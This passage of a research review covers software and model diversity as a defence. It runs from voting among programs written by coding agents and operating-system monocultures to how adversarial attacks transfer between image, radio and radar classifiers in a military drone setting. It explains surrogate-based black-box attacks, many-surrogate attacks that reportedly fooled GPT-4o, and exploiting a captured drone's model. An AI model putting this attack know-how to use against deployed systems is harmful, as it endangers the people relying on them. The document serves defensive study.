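|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, 1986 | 702 | 37 | 1 |
| 20 by NASA's teams, 1991 | 6,000 | 200 | 110 at most |
| 48 by coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

The students' programs failed about 19 times less often when three of them voted, but the improvement would have been more than 600 times if their failures had been independent. NASA's programs came closest to failing independently. The coding agents' programs were the most reliable individually but gained the least from voting, because so many of them had the same fault.

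Even the agents' threefold improvement is due in large part to one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, 56 percent of all failures across the 48 programs. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each, so the average of 131 for a vote of three is only about a quarter lower. Voting removed most of the bad program's failures but did not remove the shared fault.

The rest of the distribution shows the same pattern. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst voting trio 419 times, exactly the number of inputs affected by the shared fault. At the 95th percentile, where 95 percent of programs or trios do at least as well, failures fell only from 429 to 419. But voting raised the proportion that never failed, from 56 percent of single programs to 68 percent of trios. Ron and his colleagues take this as support for Les Hatton's argument, in his 1997 comparison of several versions with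 one good one, that using several can help even when their failures are correlated.

On this task, a buyer could have done better by choosing the right supplier. None of the eleven admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so any of them alone would have matched or beaten every vote. But nobody knew that before the test, and a vote protects a buyer who has unknowingly picked a bad program.

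### Does it help to use different models?

One task can't show whether sharing a model matters more than sharing a language or a prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. They asked twelve models to solve each problem in five languages and with three prompt styles, and discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests. They then simulated votes among the remaining programs.

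Their main measure is the improvement in reliability from voting, divided by the improvement voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. A score of 1 means that voting worked as well as it would have with independent failures, and a score of 0 means that it made no difference.

Votes of three scored 0.43 and votes of five scored 0.44, so going from three programs to five captured little more of the possible gain, presumably because the extra programs tended to fail on the same inputs as the first three. In absolute terms, the average chance that a program would pass every test for its problem rose from 0.88 to 0.91 with five versions.

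Using different models mattered most. When one model wrote all the versions, the score fell to 0.27 for votes of three and 0.24 for votes of five. Mixing models brought it back to 0.44. Varying the language mattered less, since votes of three within one language scored 0.37, and varying the style of prompt hardly mattered. A supplier who offers three versions generated by the same model is therefore selling much less protection than a buyer would expect from three versions.

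The choice of models can also matter. The least correlated pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 for votes of three and 0.69 for votes of five. But the most reliable combination of two models, at 0.97, was slightly less reliable than GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat the best single model, so it makes sense to test that model before paying for several.

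These results may not hold for the strongest current models. The twelve models included several small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the stronger models shared fewer failures with the others. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Contest problems are also much clearer than most real requirements, so the tests left out unclear requirements, a common source of shared mistakes.

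Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a weakness. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which involved working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Someone who understood that mistake could probably construct a grid that would make many of them fail at once.

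Nobody in these four experiments was trying to make the programs fail. The inputs were random or came from test suites meant to cover ordinary and extreme cases. Voting helped on average against such accidental faults, even though the failures were always correlated. A random input triggers the circle mistake about once in 2,400 cases, but an enemy who knew about the mistake could choose inputs to trigger it every time, which would defeat almost a third of the possible trios of programs.

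## Has diversity stopped attackers in ordinary computing?

Operating systems and web servers have faced deliberate attackers for decades, so they provide evidence of how well diversity stops attacks, which experiments with random inputs can't. Diversity has limited how far some attacks spread, although researchers have mostly counted the flaws that systems share rather than the attacks that failed. Military AI is exposed to the same kinds of attack, because an enemy can target the operating system, drivers and machine-learning libraries that a recogniser depends on instead of the model.

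### The monoculture argument

The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, could infect only a few types of machine, so the others escaped. By 2003 there was much less variety. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It argued that the Slammer and Nimda worms had spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Adding spare computers doesn't help if the worm can infect them too.

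Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. This limit would not entirely remove the monoculture risk, though they claimed it would, because one exploit could still disable half the computers, and many organisations can't work with only the other half. A worm could also carry exploits for several operating systems, just as the Nimda worm could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities.

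The report was controversial partly because its publisher, an industry association, had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance. After the report came out, Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

One objection to diversity was that organisations should first look after the systems they had. Weimer (2003), in *Re: CyberInsecurity*, a message to a security mailing list, complained that most companies with uniform systems had taken no countermeasures against recent malware, and pointed to the staffing costs of diversity. Slammer was evidence for his complaint, since Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm struck. But Geer and colleagues had already pointed out in their report that few users could keep up with a patch every six days, and that operators of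 critical systems hesitated to install patches that might break something. Patching also cannot fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and a hostile state could save such a flaw for a war.

### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intrusions. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The update did not crash Macs or Linux computers running Falcon, so organisations that used several operating systems kept some of their machines working.

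The failure was an accident, but it gives a rough measure of the damage an enemy could do by taking over a component like Falcon. It also shows a weakness in the proposed 50 percent limit. Falcon ran on only a small share of the world's computers, but many of those belonged to organisations that many others depended on. A military that buys models from three vendors could lose all three at once if the same security software crashes the computers they run on. A fault in a shared cloud or chip could have the same effect.

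### How many flaws do operating systems share?

In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted the flaws that 11 server operating systems had in common. They used reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and had 2,270 vulnerabilities left after removing vague, disputed and duplicate entries.

The table shows some of the pairs. The last column covers servers without optional applications and counts only flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network.

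| Pair | All shared flaws | Shared flaws, stripped-down servers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Windows Server 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the overlap in flaws between operating systems comes from common ancestry. Windows Server 2008 had 334 recorded flaws, and 84 percent of them were also in Windows Server 2003, so running both would have added little protection. Systems from different families shared very few flaws. On stripped-down servers, about a third of the 55 possible pairs of operating systems shared none.

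Larger groups of systems shared even fewer flaws. The published counts imply about 555 distinct flaws in the stripped-down servers. Of these, 130 affected exactly two systems, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more. This is encouraging for a design that needs a majority of its computers to stay uncompromised, provided that they run systems from different families.

The few widespread flaws tended to be in functions that every system needs. The most widespread flaw involved TCP, the protocol that manages internet connections, and affected three BSD systems and three versions of Windows. Another involved the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and affected three Linux systems and two versions of Windows. Garcia and colleagues attribute this second flaw to BIND, a popular name-server program. But Windows has its own name server, so the flaw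 probably came from the protocol that both programs followed. If so, it resembles the mistakes that separate teams made because they worked from the same specification.

Three of the seven most widespread flaws were in TCP, and all three let an attacker make a system unavailable but not read or change its data. Garcia and his colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, but it is less so when the system is a drone, because an enemy may want only to stop it from working.

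Attacks can be much harder when computers share few flaws. Garcia and his colleagues consider systems built from four computers that keep working correctly if one is compromised. If all four are identical, an attacker with one previously unknown flaw can compromise them all. If they share no flaws, he needs two, and somebody may patch the first while he is still looking for the second.

These are counts of published flaws, so they don't show how often diversity has stopped an attack. They may overstate the danger, because a flaw common to two systems may still require a separate exploit for each. But Garcia and his colleagues cite an analysis of 2,356 US government vulnerability notes that found more overlap, with 21 percent of the vulnerabilities affecting products from more than one vendor. That analysis included all kinds of software, and a military AI system would also contain much more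 than an operating system. If three vendors use the same library to load their models, for instance, different operating systems may not protect them from a flaw in that library.

### What should a defender diversify?

The same set of computers can be strong against one attack and weak against another. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which was meant to keep the service running on its own. Bombing them all would take about 13 times the effort of bombing one, and guessing a different password for each would take 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if they all had the same back door, breaking into all 13 would be hardly more difficult than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server were enough to subvert the whole group, extra servers would only give an attacker more places to start.

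A defender can assess each of these threats separately, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but Littlewood and Strigini think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A military therefore can't expect to estimate reliably the chance that an enemy will defeat two systems together. It may still be able to show that one design is better than another across a wide range of plausible estimates.

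The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes diversity in its catalogue of security controls as SC-29, "Heterogeneity", under which an organisation uses diverse technologies for components it chooses. NIST explains, in text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-29 Mappings*, that this makes an attack method used against one component less likely to work on others, and that it also protects against common-cause failures, including those from supply-chain attacks. NIST warns, however, that the added complexity and management overhead could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

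NIST leaves this control out of its standard packages, the low, moderate and high baselines, according to CSF Tools' *SC-29*. Even a system that needs the high baseline therefore doesn't have to be diverse unless someone adds the requirement. NIST also has a separate set of enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.1e*, a compliance vendor's paraphrase, describes one that calls for variety in chosen components, such as different vendors for servers and users' computers.

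### Making one input unable to compromise every variant

Software can also produce variety automatically, without a second vendor. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add what eWeek called "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista. One common technique loads parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attack that relies on a particular address will probably crash the program. Attackers have got around this by guessing the addresses or making programs leak them.

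Cox, Evans and colleagues, in *N-Variant Systems*, proposed a method in 2006 that needs no secret. One of them was John Knight, who had run the experiment with 27 programs. Their method starts with one program and mechanically creates variants that do the same job but differ in a precisely chosen way. With two variants, it works as follows:

1. The first variant can use only memory addresses that begin with a 0, and the second only addresses that begin with a 1.
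2. A component called the polygrapher copies each incoming request to both variants.
3. On normal requests, both variants do the same thing at their own addresses.
4. Suppose an attack tries to overwrite memory at a particular address. The address must begin with either 0 or 1, so it is invalid in one of the variants, and that variant crashes.
5. A monitor lets data out only when both variants ask to send the same thing. It detects the crash before the other variant can send anything, and restarts both in a clean state.

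Even an attacker who knows all of this has no address that works in both variants. The argument requires the variants to stay in equivalent states whenever the input is normal, which Cox and his colleagues call normal equivalence. It also requires that any attack of the stated class that compromises one variant set off an alarm in another.

Separately written programs aren't guaranteed to have the second property, however different they look. Cox and his colleagues considered running one variant on an Intel-type processor and the other on a PowerPC, which uses different instructions. They rejected this because they would have had to prove that no malicious sequence of bits could run on both. Two programmers had won a contest in 1984 with a sequence that ran on two different kinds of computer. To stop injected code, Cox and his colleagues gave each variant its own tag and put it in front of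 every instruction. The variants were nearly identical, but injected instructions could carry the right tag for at most one of them.

The guarantee covers only some attacks. Giving the variants different addresses doesn't stop an attack that finds its target by its distance from another item in memory, and tags don't stop an attacker who misuses instructions already in the program. The general scheme needs three variants to cover two classes of attack, because each class requires a pair that differs only in the relevant way. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, later extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data.

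The full proof applies to an ideal system, even for the attacks it covers. Cox and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could completely prove normal equivalence for real software, so their version compared the variants only at system calls (requests to the operating system). If an attacker can first put the variants into different states without the monitor detecting it, a later attack may compromise one and leave the other running normally.

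Cox and his colleagues tested an early version of their system against known and purpose-built exploits. On a web server with address partitioning, a later version increased the response time by 18 percent under light load and roughly halved the data the server could deliver under heavy load, because it did all the computing twice. That could be a problem on a drone with a small computer. They also count it as a success if an attack shuts the service down, whereas a drone might crash if its flight software stopped to restart.

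### Why trained models lack this guarantee

No equivalent proof is known for two image models shown a truck painted to fool them. The proof for software starts by describing the attack exactly, for example as an attempt to use a particular memory address. Nobody has a comparable description of every paint pattern that leaves a truck recognisable to a person but not to a model.

Even with such a description, an engineer would still need a way to make the patterns that fool one model fail on the other. Engineers can choose which addresses a program can use, but they can't directly set which patterns a model responds to, because training determines those. Separately trained models also lack normal equivalence. They disagree about some ordinary pictures, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would give false alarms.

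Researchers can prove that some image models resist certain precisely defined changes, such as altering each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, but a coat of paint changes far more than that. Designers can also get guarantees by dividing up the data. If three models learn from separate sets of pictures and an enemy tampers with only one set, he can corrupt only one model this way, so the vote is still correct whenever the other two are right. Similarly, if each model looks at a different part of a picture, a small patch can affect only the models whose part contains it. But neither arrangement guarantees anything against paint that covers the whole truck, and each model has either fewer pictures to learn from or less of the truck to look at.

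## Does an attack on one model work on another?

Researchers measure how often a pattern that fools one image model also fools another, because no proof guarantees that it won't. Their results range from almost never to more than 80 percent of the time. The rate depends mainly on what the two models have in common, how much attackers can change the picture, and how many models they can practise on.

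### Practising on a surrogate

To attack a model he can't examine, an attacker first gets a surrogate by training his own model or downloading a public one. He then looks for an input that defeats the surrogate, which is comparatively easy because he can see its internal numbers and calculate which changes to a picture increase its error most. Finally, he uses the same input on the target.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. Attacks can also be untargeted, causing any wrong answer, as when paint stops a drone from recognising a truck, or targeted, causing a particular wrong answer, as when a marking makes an ambulance look like an armoured vehicle to the drone.

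Most experiments limit how far the attacker can change each pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a limit of 4 means no value may change by more than 4, which people rarely notice. A limit of 16 can leave visible noise. Success rates at different limits aren't directly comparable, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training examples. This should have been rare if each network's weaknesses were just accidents of its own training.

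### Why models share weaknesses

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different models learn the same predictive but fragile features. A model will use any pattern that helps it guess the labels of its training pictures, including faint textures that people don't notice. To test this, they altered pictures until a network misread them, changed each label to the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. Although these labels looked wrong to a person, the new network still did much better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the faint patterns must carry information about what a picture shows. Models that two vendors train on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same patterns, and an enemy who tampers with those patterns can fool both.

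In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many independent changes to a picture, or dimensions, an attacker can combine freely and still fool a model. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite the 2017 finding that transferable adversarial examples may fill a region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions each model's vulnerable region has, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap. This doesn't explain why the regions overlap, so it is compatible with the explanation from shared features.

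Ambra Demontis and colleagues related transfer to three quantities that researchers can measure:

- how sensitive the target is to small changes in its input;
- how closely the changes that most harm the surrogate match those that most harm the target, which is called gradient alignment;
- how much the surrogate's errors would vary if it had learned from a different sample of data.

Demontis and her colleagues concluded that simpler surrogates, whose errors vary less, produce attacks that transfer better. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested this on commercial cloud services for recognising images and found that surrogates of medium depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones. That study measured complexity by counting layers and parameters, so it doesn't refute their result, but it makes the result harder to apply. It also found no architecture that was consistently the best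 surrogate for cloud services, so defenders can't protect themselves by preparing for attacks from one kind of model.

### Hardened models make better surrogates

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to attack by including attacked pictures in its training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that models trained this way share more weaknesses. This suggests that fragile features don't fully explain transfer, because these models rely less on such features and would otherwise be expected to share fewer weaknesses.

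They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 pictures, with a limit of 16, and measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

| Pictures shown to the targets | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
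|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78% correct | 64% correct |
| Altered on ordinary surrogates | 33% correct | 48% correct |
| Altered on adversarially trained surrogates | 27% correct | 13% correct |

Adversarial training protected target models fairly well against attacks built on ordinary surrogate models, but made them more vulnerable than ordinary targets to attacks built on surrogates that were also adversarially trained. This held for both convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and transformers, which can compare distant parts of an image directly.

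Awad and colleagues suggest that resistant models come to rely on the same large features. In their ostrich example, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. A pattern that disrupts the head and legs is likely to work on any model that relies on them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures can't establish it.

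The size of the changes is a bigger concern. The models had trained against changes of up to 2, and the attack used 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that untargeted tests at 16 overstate transfer, because changes that large can damage a picture for every model. Such damage may have made the worst results worse, but it can't alone explain the table, since attacks built on ordinary surrogates had the same limit and did much less harm to the hardened targets.

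Wang and colleagues therefore used a limit of 4 for their main tests and counted only pictures that all the systems had classified correctly before the attack. They still found shared weaknesses. One test compared systems that had the same classifier but different purifiers, which clean a picture before it reaches the classifier. Attacks built using one purifier defeated systems with other purifiers 80.4 percent of the time on average. Changing only the purifier thus added little protection, but complete systems from different vendors might share fewer weaknesses.

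They also found that attacks can transfer weakly between two models with the same architecture if only one has been hardened. A ministry that requires every vendor to harden its model in the same way may therefore get stronger models whose remaining weaknesses overlap more.

Using a surrogate from the target's family can matter more than using a hardened one. In three of the families that Awad and his colleagues tested, attacks built on the ordinary surrogate worked better against an ordinary, larger model from the same family than attacks built on the hardened surrogate. For example, attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet-201 from 75 percent to 8 percent. Attacks built on an ordinary MobileNetV2 cut a hardened transformer's accuracy only from 68 percent to 57 percent.

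### Which similarities matter most?

Two vendors' models can share an architecture, training data or both, so comparing finished products doesn't show which similarity causes an attack to transfer between them. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these factors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by training 60 models to classify face images as genuine or manipulated.

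Mamede and his colleagues built 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. Pretraining is the general training a network receives before it learns its particular task. Half the detectors had first learned to classify everyday objects, and the other half to recognise faces. The researchers then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, with a limit of 8, to make each detector in turn accept them as genuine, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors.

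The study used two attack methods. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks, and CW–EOT searches for changes that still work after slight rotation, shifting, resizing and added noise. Both succeeded almost every time on the detector used to build the attack. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7 percent of the time on average and CW–EOT 20 percent.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when two detectors shared one property, with the other main properties held fixed.

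| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

If a buyer asked only for different architectures, this would remove the largest advantage for AutoAttack but leave the two largest for CW–EOT. Pretraining matters especially because many companies start from the same public models. If a vendor fine-tunes one of these on pictures of military vehicles, an enemy can download the same public model, and Mamede and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not erase the public model's weaknesses.

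The low averages also understate what a well-equipped attacker could do, because they reflect the choice of a single surrogate without knowing how well it matches the target. Mamede and his colleagues calculated an upper limit by counting a picture as vulnerable if any attack from any permitted surrogate worked. Even after they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or were trained on all the manipulated pictures used to train the target, the limit averaged 64 percent. When they allowed every other detector as a surrogate, it was 96 percent.

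The 64 percent figure is based on at least 60 attempts per picture, two from each of the 30 or more remaining surrogates. An attacker would also need to find out which attempts worked. The permitted surrogates could share the target's pretraining, so models from vendors who pretrain separately might be fooled less often. Many of the detectors also performed fairly poorly on kinds of manipulation they hadn't been trained on, and better detectors might be harder to fool.

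### Attacking many surrogates at once

A pattern built on one surrogate may depend on a quirk of that surrogate. If the pattern has to work on many surrogates, it is more likely to depend on something they share, and so more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 public image classifiers as surrogates to build attacks on seven others. They altered 100 pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make the targets classify them as one of five chosen things, such as a car or a ship. Success rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Using many surrogates improved the results against image classifiers by more than 30 percent. With a set of public image encoders as surrogates,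 the attacks also succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose weights the researchers could not see.

This is closely related to Eckhardt and Lee's model of coincident failures, in which θ(x) is the proportion of all possible versions that fail on input x. An attacker can learn very little about θ(x) from one surrogate, but with 64 he can estimate it and search for inputs where it is high. Like Eckhardt and Lee, Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that all the models are random draws from one population, but they acknowledge that public models don't strictly meet this assumption.

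A vote among similar models offers little protection. Suppose an attacker finds a pattern that fools 90 percent of a population of models. If a military draws three models at random from that population, the majority will be wrong 97 percent of the time. With five models, that rises to 99 percent. Extra versions help only if they come from a population that the attacker's surrogate models represent poorly.

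Differences in architecture have sometimes limited how well an attack transfers. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack built on several surrogates succeeded about 78 percent of the time on two convolutional networks, but only 30 and 34 percent on two transformers. A newer method may have narrowed this gap. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.5 percent on four transformers using a single convolutional surrogate, 13.7 points better than an earlier method. The two results may not be comparable, because success depends heavily on how much an attack can change the image. Still, future attacks may overcome architectural differences that protect against current ones.

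Adding surrogate models doesn't always help the attacker. Liu and his colleagues found that, with common methods, the changes that would fool different models increasingly cancelled each other out as they added models, until the search stalled. They had to use methods that favour changes the models agree on. This suggests that much of what fools any one model is specific to that model, and that the shared part is harder to find.

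### Estimating the risk for a particular pair

A buyer can't test every attack from every possible surrogate. Cox and Bunzel propose testing a model against a few surrogates, including at least one that closely resembles it and one that does not. They would then use regression, a statistical method for fitting a relationship to data, to estimate the wider risk.

Cox and Bunzel measure how similar two networks are with centred kernel alignment, which compares their internal responses to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, so they suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar. It makes sense to include dissimilar surrogates because, in the deepfake experiment, they could be dangerous when an attacker had many of them.

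Cox and Bunzel present no experiments, so it is unclear how accurate the estimates would be. The method also requires access to each model's internal responses, which a ministry would have to negotiate with its vendors. The ministry might use low scores to find promising pairs of models for a vote, but it would still have to test each pair by attacking both models together.

### Radio signals and radar images

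Attacks also transfer between models that classify radio signals. Military listeners can use such models to identify a signal's modulation, which is the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. They need to know the modulation to eavesdrop. The sender can add a small disturbance to the signal to make the listener's model fail.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) found that a disturbance built on a substitute network worked about as well as one built on the target, although the two networks had different architectures. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) found that disturbances from two substitute networks left an undefended model wrong about 36 percent of the time. Some of these errors were probably ordinary mistakes,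 since the model was still wrong about 21 percent of the time when the disturbance from one of the substitutes had a tenth of the power.

The same experiment lends some support to the idea that transfer depends on the target's sensitivity. Zhang and his colleagues trained a model that was less than a quarter as sensitive to small changes as the undefended one. Under the stronger attack from one surrogate, its error rate was 20 percent, compared with about 37 percent for the undefended model.

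The locations of the receivers can matter more than the design of their models. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that giving the surrogate more layers than the target made almost no difference. But effects such as reflections and movement change a signal on its way to a receiver, so a surrogate trained on signals received in one place may differ a lot from a target trained on signals received in another. The paper therefore warns against assuming that attacks will transfer over the air.

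Attacks on models that interpret radar images can transfer much better between some pairs of models than others. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated an attack that places corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong radar echo, around a vehicle. Layouts designed on the AConvNet network fooled the AlexNet network 76.9 percent of the time. Layouts designed on other networks were less effective against networks they weren't designed on, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target throughout.

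These results may overstate how well attacks transfer. According to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), in most research on transfer between radar models, the surrogate and the target are trained on data from the same source. An enemy without access to real images from the target's radar might have to train a surrogate on simulated ones.

### From altered pictures to painted trucks

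Attacks could succeed more or less often in the field than in the laboratory. An enemy who paints a truck doesn't have to keep his changes invisible, so he can alter its appearance far more than a limit of 16 allows. But he can't control each pixel, and the pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in rain and low sun, and after the truck has driven through mud.

Designing an attack to survive changes in the camera's view might also help it transfer to other models. CW–EOT, which looks for changes that survive small shifts and rotations, transferred almost three times as well as AutoAttack between deepfake detectors. But the two methods differ in other ways too, and CW–EOT allowed for rotations of at most 3 degrees, which is tiny compared with how a drone's view changes as it approaches a truck.

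Very simple patterns may transfer well between models. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) describes image filters defined by only nine numbers, which fooled neural networks on 30 to 80 percent of pictures. It reports that the filters transfer well, and suggests that nine numbers are too few to encode the peculiarities of one model. Bold stripes are also a simple pattern, so they may transfer too, but the filters change a digital image and adapt to its contents, which paint can't do.

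The rates also mean something different for a drone. In most of these experiments, the attacker made a new pattern for each picture, and the rate is the share of pictures on which it worked. A truck has one coat of paint, which an approaching drone films in many frames. If the paint fools a second model in 20 percent of frames, that model may still detect the truck in the rest. The model's failures could also cluster, so that the truck is hidden from one side and visible from the other.

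Causing a particular mistake in an unseen model is harder than causing just any mistake. Wang and colleagues found that most targeted attacks had almost no success on other models at a limit of 4. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* reported some success for every kind of attack tested on cloud services, but targeted methods did worse than untargeted ones. So an enemy who wants three models to miss a truck has a better chance than one who wants all three to mistake an ambulance for the same kind of armoured vehicle. This advantage for the defender shrinks when the models have few possible answers. A model that chooses between "vehicle" and "no vehicle" can be wrong about a truck in only one way, so any attack that makes it fail also produces the answer the enemy wants.

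### When the enemy captures a drone

Some attack drones come down without exploding. If the enemy recovers one and can extract its model, they no longer need a surrogate. In the deepfake experiment, having the target model itself raised the average success rate from 7 or 20 percent to nearly 100 percent. Encryption can make extraction harder, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so a skilled enemy with several intact drones may eventually succeed.

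Voting still helps if an attacker captures only one of the three models. Suppose he builds a pattern that always fools model A and has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of the other two, B and C. The vote fails if the pattern also fools B or C. The chance of that is between 20 and 40 percent, depending on how much their failures overlap.

A drone that carries three models and combines their votes exposes all three models and the voting rule when it is captured. The enemy can then test patterns against the complete system as often as he likes. In a mixed fleet, where each drone carries one model, he needs to capture one drone of each kind. If the force flies thousands of each kind, that may only delay him.

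Retraining a model after the enemy captures a copy may defeat the pattern he has painted on his trucks. However, the retrained model will usually share its architecture, its pretraining and most of its training pictures with the captured one, which makes the captured one an excellent surrogate for designing new attacks. It would be less useful against a model with a different origin, especially one that the military had kept in reserve and never flown where the enemy could capture it.

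## Can models be trained so that they do not share weaknesses?

Developers can train several models together so that a pattern built to fool one rarely fools the others. The best of these methods cut the share of such patterns that also fool another model from more than 60 percent to about 5 percent. But an enemy who has copies of all the models can search for a single pattern that fools them together, and researchers who have tried this have usually succeeded.

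### Training models to differ

In ordinary training, a model learns to put as much probability as possible on the correct answer for each training picture. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which measures how far it falls short of that goal. To make models differ, developers train several at once and change the loss to reward differences between them. The main methods reward different kinds of difference.

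In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose two models both recognise a truck, and both give most of the remaining probability to "ship". A small change to the picture might then push both of them to "ship". Pang's method encourages one model to lean towards "ship" and the other towards "car". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write its loss for a picture x with correct answer y as

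L(x, y) = Σ LCE(fₘ(x), y) − α H(f(x)) − β Vol²

LCE is the ordinary loss of model m, summed over all the models. H is the entropy of their combined output, which is higher when the probability is spread over more answers. Vol is the volume spanned by a set of arrows, one per model. Each arrow is the model's list of probabilities with the leading answer removed, scaled to length one. For two models, Vol is the area of a parallelogram, which is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The constants α and β set the weight of diversity relative to accuracy.

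The volume term can't help a detector with only two possible answers, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". Dropping the leading answer leaves a single number, so all the arrows lie on one line and the volume is always zero.

Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi, also in 2019, compared the models' gradients instead. A model's gradient at a picture is the direction of change that increases its loss fastest, which is where an attacker would start. Their method tries to reduce the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of models:

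cos(gA, gB) = (gA · gB) / (|gA| |gB|)

This is 1 if the same change does most harm to both models, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and −1 if whatever harms one model helps the other. It is closely related to the gradient alignment that Demontis and her colleagues linked to transfer. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a picture, and an attack can make much larger ones.

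Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to separate the fragile features that the models rely on. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work. For two models, A and B, the method is as follows:

1. Take two training pictures, such as a truck and a ship.
2. Alter the ship picture slightly until model A's internal response to it resembles its response to the truck. A person still sees a ship, but model A will probably answer "truck".
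3. Train model B to answer "ship" for the altered picture.
4. Swap the models' roles, and repeat with new pictures.

The second step finds a faint pattern that A takes for a truck, and the third teaches B to ignore it. With more than two models, each model i minimises the average of

Σ LCE(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ)

where x′ⱼ is a picture altered using model j, yₛ is its original label ("ship" in the example), and the sum covers every model except i.

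Adversarial training uses attacks on the model being trained, which forces it to give up many of its fragile features. DVERGE instead trains each model on attacks against the other models, so it can keep fragile features that the others don't use. Yang and colleagues wanted to keep some of these features because they help models classify ordinary pictures.

### Low transfer is not enough

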